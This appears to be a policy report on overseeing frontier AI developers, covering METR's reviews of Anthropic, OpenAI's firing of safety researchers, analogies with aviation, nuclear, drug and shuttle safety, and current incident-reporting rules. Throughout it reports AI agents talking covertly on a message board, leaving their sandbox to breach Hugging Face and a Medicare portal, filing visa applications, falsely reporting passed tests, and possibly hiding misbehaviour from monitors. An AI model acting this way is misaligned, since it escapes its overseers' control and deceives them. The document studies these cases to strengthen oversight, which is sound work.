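Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. The section argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. It concedes that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some faults may appear only in situations that its tests don't cover.

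Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the safeguards or how Anthropic had trained them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

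Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would have reached a similar overall verdict but trusted the monitoring too much. That overconfidence would matter more for the next model, whose greater ability would remove the main reason for thinking the risk was low.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report. They couldn't run tests or search the logs, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. For a later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning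 threshold for speeding up AI research. The reviews show that a company will sometimes let an evaluator see its private evidence and publish a disagreement. Because they cover different risks, they can't show how much the extra data changed METR's conclusions.

### How far a company's guests can check it

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" at Anthropic, including to its training processes, and compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares office space with some of them. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people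 for the job.

These are good reasons to establish access in law and to pay for more than one evaluator. METR's findings still have value, since it used its access to criticise Anthropic's report in public. But its independence won't be fully tested unless it finds something that would stop a profitable launch.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on safety tests. An evaluator who announces that a company has passed is therefore asking the public to trust an opinion. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach but writes for herself, would rather have companies publish the evidence so that many people can debate how to interpret it. That would also reduce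 the advantage of people inside a company or a merged project.

Some evidence can't be published safely, and even sharing it privately carries risks. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, someone probed METR's systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data through an address that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An outside laboratory that held unreleased weights from several companies would need security closer to that of the companies themselves, which is expensive for a non-profit.

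### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can tell them where to look. It emerged in early October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

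On 9 October, OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it had fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not specify what the researchers had done.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was being fired because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired them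 for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, they also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

Both accounts may be partly true. OpenAI could have authorised the contact and still objected to something the researchers passed on, and nobody has published the messages that would settle the question. The three also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Either way, other employees now know that contact with an invited evaluator can end in dismissal, and they don't know exactly what is allowed. A company could reduce the fear of dismissal by listing in advance what staff may tell evaluators, and by letting someone other than their managers rule on doubtful cases.

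### Whether a merger would help researchers

Merging several companies' AI projects would change who decides how much compute goes to safety and remove one reason for giving it too little, but it would not guarantee safety a larger share. Suppose five companies each have 100 units of compute and use four units for safety, 20 in all. A merged project with 500 units would no longer need to match its rivals' products, so it could raise the share to 10% and use 50. But if its leaders, or the governments behind it, wanted the most capable system as early as possible, they could cut the share to 2% and use 10.

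OpenAI's history shows how weak an internal promise can be. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling AI far more capable than people. Fortune reported the following May that the team responsible had never received close to that amount, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Competition may explain this, as supporters of a merger would say. But the team had no way to enforce the pledge, and a team inside a single merged project would have none either unless the project's founding law gave it one.

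People outside the project could easily lose access. At present, a researcher turned away by one company can study another company's models, and Gray Swan can compare 20 models. With one owner, a refusal would be final, and a dismissed employee would have no rival laboratory to go to. A plan like MacAskill's, which bans frontier training outside the project, could also stop anyone from training open models close to the frontier, depending on where it sets the limit. Security rules would push the project to admit fewer visitors and show them less.

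Legislators could give researchers much of the benefit of a merger without one by requiring companies to provide access. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends safe harbours for third-party evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. Amodei proposed in November 2026 that the law require evaluators inside frontier companies. If the companies could no longer send these evaluators away, this would answer part of Gyges's objection.

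A workable rule would match the level of access to the research question. Any qualified researcher might get output probabilities and fine-tuning, while reward code and checkpoints would stay on the company's computers, where approved investigators could run experiments but not copy anything. An independent body would approve the investigators and hear appeals, since a company that chose its own critics would be tempted to choose mild ones. Outside investigators would still get access more slowly than the company's own staff. They also couldn't make all the comparisons they needed if companies' systems were too different to repeat the same experiment on each one.

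Legislators could reserve compute in the same way. One per cent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 would be $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's total funding. In the example of five companies, a 2% reserve would give outsiders 10 units, and the companies' own safety teams could keep their 20. Those 10 units are as much as the merged project would devote to safety if it neglected the subject. The reserve would have to consist of time on current machines, close to the models under study. Otherwise companies could meet the quota with old chips that can't run their newest systems. Someone would also have to check that companies didn't reclassify existing safety work as part of the reserve.

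A single project would still have an advantage in the largest experiments, such as repeating a whole frontier training run with one change. A 1% reserve would not cover many of those, and no company would willingly interrupt its next model for one. But a government could buy such an experiment as a one-off, and researchers have so far rarely needed one that large to explain a failure.

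## What aviation, nuclear power, drug safety and spaceflight show

Airlines, nuclear utilities and health insurers have shared safety records while remaining separate organisations. In several disasters, however, one organisation had the warning signs in its own files and did not act on them. These histories are relevant to two assumptions behind the case for a single project, that competitors won't share enough and that an owner will notice what its archive contains.

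None of these industries ran a controlled experiment. A safe industry with a good reporting system may owe its safety to better machines or stricter rules, so tracing individual warnings to see whom they reached is more useful than comparing safety records.

### Why American pilots report their own mistakes

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a controller and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but according to NASA (2021), no system existed for passing the information to other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

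The government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976 with funding from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report hazards, including their own errors. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and sometimes phone the reporter for details. NASA then removes all identifying information, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroys the original. The reports that analysts select for full study go into a public database.

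Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or anyone with another violation in the previous five years. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity, and Wei and Heim call it the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator.

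By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or one for roughly every 280 reports. One 2023 alert concerned a radio beacon, Gipper. Aircraft sometimes circle near the beacon while they wait, and the en-route chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for circling. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and promised to correct the charts. ASRS has no authority over anyone, so NASA couldn't order the correction.

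The Aviation Safety Reporting System depends on people knowing that something went wrong. A pilot who narrowly misses a mountain will usually find out, and the controller and radar may provide more evidence, but a user whose AI agent falsely reports that its tests passed may never suspect anything. Immunity would encourage AI company employees to report what they notice, but it would do little to reveal faults that go unnoticed.

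### How competing airlines pool flight data

Flight recorders capture things that pilots miss or don't report. Since 2007, airlines, many of which compete for the same passengers, have shared recorder data and staff reports through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). It began with a handful of airlines and had 41 by September 2020. The US transport department's auditor reports that, by the FAA's estimate, those 41 accounted for 99% of air carrier operations (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2021).

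Under the rules described on ASIAS's *About* page, each airline owns the data it submits, no other member can open it directly, and nobody may use it to punish anyone. The non-profit MITRE stores and analyses the data. Airlines first remove the names of crews and companies, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013). A board with members from government, airlines, manufacturers and unions approves every analysis. Airlines can then compare their own figures with those for the whole group.

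One hazard that ASIAS confirmed was crews trying to take off with flaps retracted. Flaps are panels that extend from the wings to provide lift at low speed, and without them an airliner may fail to climb. FAA's *SAFO 14005* (2014), an alert to airlines, reported that wrong flap settings at take-off were rare. When the error was discovered during the take-off run, the crew stopped in about half of the cases and in the rest moved the flaps while the aircraft continued to accelerate.

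The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint government and industry group, then studied the causes. CAST's *Procedures for Takeoff Configuration* (2022) reports that the recorder data showed the error was more likely in winter, on flights more than an hour late, and when crews had not set the flaps before taxiing. Pilots' written reports showed that the main reason was distraction and workload. CAST advised airlines to set flaps before taxiing where they could. It adopted this advice in October 2016, almost two years after the FAA's alert, and recorded the airlines' changes as complete in April 2022.

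This is good evidence that competitors can find and explain a rare, shared fault without merging. It also shows that a voluntary system can be slow to change practice after a finding. An AI company may release several models in the time CAST took to move from alert to advice.

ASIAS had gaps in its early years. In 2013 its members accounted for 95% of operations by the larger airlines, but ASIAS had recorder data for only about 41%. One airline captured 60% to 75% of its data because it lacked staff to download the rest. Airlines also categorised reports inconsistently, so MITRE had to convert them to a common scheme.

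The confidentiality that persuades airlines to take part also keeps evidence from the regulator's own inspectors. In the 2013 audit, 74% of the inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS said national trends from the confidential data would improve their oversight. The FAA had planned to give its safety staff some of this information in 2010, but inspectors still had no access to national trends when the auditor returned in 2021. The FAA still favours protecting such data. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October order that protects certain information shared by industry groups.

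AI developers would find such an arrangement harder to copy, partly because they don't agree on what counts as a training episode or an incident. Speed, altitude and flap angle mean the same thing at every airline. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. Reward code is also a trade secret, while flap settings reveal little that a rival airline could profit from.

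According to the timeline in ASIAS's *About*, the rate of fatal airline accidents fell by 83% in the decade before the programme began, so ASIAS should not be credited with the safety of American airlines as a whole. The flap study is better evidence because CAST can trace a hazard from the data to a change in procedure, although nobody knows how many accidents that change prevented.

### Close calls over the Potomac

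On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, found that several sets of records had contained evidence of the danger. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gives these figures for encounters near the airport:

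| Record | What it contained | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airlines | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters in under five years | FAA quality reviewers did not normally search voluntary reports |
| Cockpit collision warnings received on the ground | About 15 a month | ASIAS had access but did not actively monitor them |
| The FAA's automatic risk detector | About 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile and 400 feet | ASIAS had access but did not actively monitor them |
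| Radar-based flight tracks | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | The FAA did not use them to track close encounters |

The NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters over a period with 944,179 commercial operations, or about one for every 62 operations (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of these encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Even these closest encounters happened about once in 11,000 operations, often enough for analysts to find them without a larger archive.

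The FAA ran the control tower, designed the helicopter routes and had access to most of the evidence. Its automatic detector produced 874 preliminary reports for the area over about three years, but reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. They mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule. They could measure distance in feet, but they had no standard definition of what distance was dangerous.

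Some of the FAA's own controllers had recognised the danger but did not have the authority to act on it. After a near collision in 2013, a group at the airport proposed moving or removing the helicopter route where the aircraft later collided. The group also asked the FAA to mark hotspots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used the term "hotspot" for hazards on the ground.

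The FAA needed to study the records it already had, but better sharing would also have helped, because the Army and the airline involved in the collision lacked records they needed. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS, and helicopter operators were largely unaware that they had set off warnings in airliners' cockpits. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. The airline belonged to ASIAS but could not see the FAA's distance data.

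ASIAS missed the danger at Washington before the collision, but it supported a study of collision risk at Denver that led to a new approach path in 2022, after a decade of effort. In November 2026, the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* found that some hazards around Washington remained nearly two years after the accident.

More alarms would not necessarily have helped. Homendy cites a study estimating that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts controllers receive are nuisance alerts, and warns that frequent false alarms may make people slower to respond to real ones. AI companies face the same problem with automatic monitors that flag thousands of harmless runs.

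The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved. AI developers could do something similar when an agent enters another organisation's system. But the NTSB learned as much as it did because Congress gave it the power to investigate, a power METR lacked at OpenAI.

### The valve at Davis-Besse

In the nuclear power industry, one warning stayed inside a single company. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and let cooling water escape. A misleading gauge reading made the operators think the system had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency supply. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the mistake did no serious damage.

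Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor had been running at nearly full power. The operators made the same mistake, and more than two hours passed before anyone shut off the leak. About half of the reactor's core melted. A control panel light had suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Similarly, an AI agent's statement that its tests passed is unreliable unless someone checks the tool log.

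Different utilities owned the two plants, but Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that one of the supplier's engineers, Joseph Kelly, had raised the problem in November 1977. In February 1978 his more senior colleague Bert Dunn wrote that the same error at full power could uncover the core and damage the fuel, and urged the company to give operators clear instructions.

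The department that dealt with customers was worried that following the new instructions might overfill the system. In August 1978 it asked another group of engineers to settle the question but got no proper answer, and the company sent no new instructions before the accident. The Kemeny commission also found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at the company's plants before Three Mile Island, and that the company had not told its customers.

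The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also received warnings. In January 1978 a member of its staff described how operators might make this error, but the agency did not alert the utilities. One of its inspectors, James Creswell, spent months pressing his concerns about Davis-Besse and finally met two commissioners six days before the accident.

Babcock & Wilcox had evidence from several plants and had engineers who understood it, which is what supporters of a single project want an AI safety team to have. But the warning stalled between departments. The operators at Three Mile Island might have heard about it sooner if the utilities had exchanged reports directly.

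In December 1979 the utilities created a body to do this, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of problems from every American nuclear plant and sends the important ones to the other plants with recommendations. Teams that include staff from other plants then visit each plant to check whether it has acted. Nobody made such checks after Babcock & Wilcox's internal memos. INPO also rates the plants and shares its ratings with the industry's executives, who dislike being seen to lag behind.

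American nuclear plants ran more safely in the decades that followed, but INPO was only one of many changes. The NRC imposed new rules, and utilities improved their training and control rooms. Davis-Besse also shows that a plant can be given a lesson and fail to use it. In 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to follow up properly on earlier experience with such leaks.

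INPO's members had an unusual reason to cooperate, since an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Most were also local monopolies that did not compete for customers. In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for drilling and warned that oil companies might worry about revealing proprietary information to competitors, which AI developers would have at least as much reason to fear.

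Reactors also change slowly, so a warning about a valve can remain useful for decades, whereas a warning about one AI model may be out of date within months. An AI version of INPO would therefore do better to visit developers much more often than INPO visits plants, and to spread lessons about practices that outlast any one model, such as checking what reward code can read.

### Sending questions to health insurers

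The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a safety system, Sentinel, that doesn't pool health records in one place. In 2007 Congress told the agency to build a system that could monitor the records of 100 million people by 2012. Sentinel began as a pilot and became a full system in 2016. Insurers and health systems convert copies of their records to a common format and keep them on their own computers. A coordinating centre sends each of them the same program, and they run it and return summary results, as in the federated query about graders. When researchers need to confirm a diagnosis, the record holders can retrieve selected patients' charts.

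One study by the pilot examined RotaTeq, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. It found about 1.5 extra cases of a dangerous bowel blockage per 100,000 infants who received a first dose. The main trial before approval had given the vaccine to about 34,000 infants, among whom a risk that small would cause only half an extra case on average. No trial of reasonable size could have found the risk. By pooling several insurers' records, the Sentinel study covered about 508,000 first doses, enough for seven or eight extra cases.

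The FDA announced the finding in June 2013, more than seven years after it approved the vaccine in February 2006. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because the pilot did not exist at first and hundreds of thousands of infants had to receive the vaccine before its effect could show. The researchers knew what to look for because a manufacturer had withdrawn an earlier rotavirus vaccine in 1999 over the same condition. Despite the finding, the FDA still considered the vaccine's benefits greater than its risks.

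A quick query can give a misleading answer. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding, so it used Sentinel's pilot to compare the drug with warfarin, an older treatment. In November 2012 it announced that bleeding did not appear to be more common with dabigatran, but the analysis had not adjusted for differences between patients, such as age and other illnesses. In 2014, a more careful FDA study of about 134,000 older patients found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and intestines.

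AI developers could collect the necessary numbers much faster. OpenAI's internal monitor would reach 508,000 coding runs in about a week. But Sentinel has two advantages that an AI equivalent would lack. Hospitals already recorded diagnoses in standard codes, mainly for billing, whereas AI companies have no common codes for deception or cheating. The insurers also didn't make the vaccine, so they had little reason to hide its side effects. In AI, the company that holds the records usually made the product, so it would be more important for inspectors to check its answers.

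### Foam loss that NASA came to accept

NASA's space shuttle comes closest to a single project. One government programme operated every shuttle, controlled the records of every flight and had no competitor. It relied on contractors for much of the work, but it could demand their data. On 1 February 2003 *Columbia* broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry.

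The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the shuttle's external tank on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. The piece that hit *Columbia* came from the tank's left bipod ramp, which had lost foam on 7 of the 72 missions on which cameras had captured it, or nearly 10%. NASA did not know about some of the seven until the board looked for them. The board also criticised the programme for keeping a large amount of data in separate databases that staff could not easily combine.

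NASA's original requirements did not allow the shuttle's external tank to shed debris that could harm the shuttle. But debris damaged the heat-resistant tiles on every flight, the crews came home safely, and managers gradually came to see the damage as a maintenance job rather than a threat to the crew. In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the tank's bipod ramp hit one of the booster rockets. Managers had formally classed earlier known foam losses from the ramp as anomalies, but not this one, and they set a deadline for studying the problem that fell after *Columbia*'s launch.

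The safe flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the rule of three, about 110 flights without a fatal foam strike rule out only risks above roughly 1 in 37 per flight. AI companies can make the same mistake when their agents repeatedly break a rule without causing harm, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board before the Hugging Face breach.

NASA had also been running aviation's confidential reporting system for more than 25 years when *Columbia* was lost. Its experience in collecting warnings from other organisations did not ensure that its own managers would listen. During the flight, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the requests.

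Foam left marks that an inspector could see and measure after landing, but a model that had learned to conceal bad behaviour might leave nothing unusual in the transcripts. An uneventful record could mean either that the model was safe or that it was good at hiding. A single AI project would therefore have weaker evidence than NASA had, and the same temptation to treat each uneventful run as proof of safety.

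The board thought better databases would not be enough, so it recommended an independent engineering authority to decide when the programme could depart from its technical requirements. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. The equivalent for an AI project would be a safety team that could stop a training run and did not report to the people trying to finish it.

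## The AI reporting rules and exchanges that exist

AI developers must already report some failures to governments, and a few companies have agreed to warn each other. Reports to a government help officials decide whether to act, but other developers benefit only if someone passes the lessons on to them, as INPO does for nuclear plants. A merged record could in principle help both officials and developers, so existing arrangements must help both to match it.

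The Hugging Face breach is a good test of the existing reporting rules and exchanges because its main facts are public and it was serious but injured no one. By late May 2026, some of OpenAI's staff had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. By 20 July, the company knew that its agents had caused the breach. With an arrangement as good as a well-run merged record, the warning would have spread in May. With a weaker one, other developers would at least have learned in July what to look for.

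### State laws in America

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find no federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test. The binding American rules are therefore state laws, and only California's is in force.

That law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. The law covers four kinds of event:

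- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI. The rule on deception comes closest to covering the breach, since the agents got around OpenAI's controls. But to apply it, officials would also have had to find that the agents deceived OpenAI and that their conduct made a catastrophe materially more likely. The warnings in May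 were even further from the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta observe that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. A shorter deadline would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI announced its role one day after confirming it.

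Deadlines would matter more in a case like the Australian one. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that its agent had breached the Medicare portal, then sent an email to a general public inbox. The company has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to give notice almost four weeks sooner, but only if the rule covered the breach and required the company to tell the victim, whereas SB 53 requires a report to California rather than Australia.

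Other developers learn little from these reports. A report under SB 53 gives the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and it is exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly summary without names, but if no breakout qualified as a reportable incident, the summary could leave out the best-known AI failures of 2026. The largest developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries might contain earlier warnings, but they are confidential too.

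### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

European law covers more kinds of harm and has a stronger regulator. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track "serious incidents" and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
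- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which adds deadlines and detail. A company that has signed the code must send a first report within two days if its model was involved in disrupting critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports should explain the causes and any safeguards that failed, and describe related patterns, including data on near misses, which is a fuller record than any other current rules require.

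OpenAI, which has signed the code, told the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the breach reportable but warns that future breaches may not be. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding.

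The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue over whether a sandbox test that ends up on someone else's servers is exempt. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The message boards that OpenAI's staff saw in May were inside the company, harmed nobody and came from models in training, so OpenAI almost certainly had no duty to report them. If the five-day deadline had applied to near misses in training, OpenAI would have had to report them by around the end of May, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

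The AI Office can demand more than companies volunteer. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office gained the power to require access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, though its evaluation unit had only 36 staff. In October it sent requests for information to OpenAI about Hugging Face and to Anthropic about the three organisations Anthropic's models had broken into. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

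*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected the office to open formal proceedings in December or January. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Of the arrangements that exist, these inquiries come closest to giving one analyst the records of two rivals. If the office asked both companies about their reward code and training histories, it could investigate whether similar training choices led to similar break-ins. But officials investigating whether companies broke the law may not look for that, and nothing obliges the office to tell Google or Meta what it finds. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation of an incident or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The Act also obliges officials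 to protect trade secrets, so they would have to rewrite a company's account before passing it on.

### Washington's voluntary system

American federal guidance has the opposite weakness, since it covers almost everything but isn't binding. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) applies mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The Hugging Face breach plainly meets its definition of a control incident. The message boards in May would have counted as near misses at least, and the unauthorised internet access probably as an incident in its own right.

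Several of the practices address what went wrong at OpenAI. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to use infrastructure only once where they can, restrict agents' communication to intended channels, and agree in advance how to score an incident's severity. An on-call engineer with such a score might not have let the June test continue. Developers should also have a channel for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour. Hugging Face could have used one when it saw the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

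The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes channels for sending incidents and near misses to the three agencies. It also lists the records that developers should keep or produce, including tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and a root cause analysis. A developer that did all this would have much of what an outside investigator needs, but could still keep most of it private.

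Even the agencies describe the scope differently. The guidance covers actions that affect nobody outside the company, whereas an NSA (2026) press release describes control incidents as "significant actions with real-world impacts". A company that relied on the press release might not report agents leaving notes on an internal server. NIST is still working on how to share incoming reports, and its November bulletin, which followed a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists incident information sharing as future work.

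The White House has used political pressure rather than law. On 29 September it published an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the background. The accord's four points concern internal controls and independent audits. Duball calls the approach self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

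The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have independent board committees review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired by several of the six companies would see failures in more than one company's files, but none of the deadlines concerns passing lessons between clients.

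A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is building a separate reporting process. After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed visa applications, the task force told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

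*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. It has until 12 February 2027, 120 days from 15 October, to decide how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability". Michael's system would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Whether it would have covered the warnings in May depends on how he defines an incident. The system's stated purpose is to warn the government, not Google or Anthropic.

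In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step toward a self-regulation standard but sees unanswered questions about governing frontier AI. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) had already proposed stricter rules. Developers would have to make a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in that case, and developers would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency, which could then gather information about the cause.

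That definition would cover near misses without anyone having to list them in advance. If a developer had claimed that its sandbox kept agents apart, a single note shared between agents would contradict the claim. But developers would write the case before public release, so it might not exist yet for a model still in training, like those that built the first message board. The rule would work better if developers had to write a case before giving a new model tools and a network connection.

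### Warnings between developers

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main exchange for sharing information directly between rivals. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and the Forum lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. They may share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. The last category includes model autonomy, so a member could probably have shared the notes that OpenAI's agents left each other in May.

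The Forum reports that a year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples that would let outsiders judge how large they were. Nothing forces a member to recognise a warning or pass it on. Anthropic and OpenAI both belonged to the exchange when Anthropic reported its smaller grading error in February 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its own error three months later. The exchange might have prompted OpenAI's search, but membership did not lead both companies to check quickly.

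The agreement also doesn't give members access to each other's files. They receive only what another company has noticed, chosen to share and described, so an analyst could learn that Alder makes false test reports but could not search Birch's transcripts for the same problem. Sharing reward code would require a more extensive agreement.

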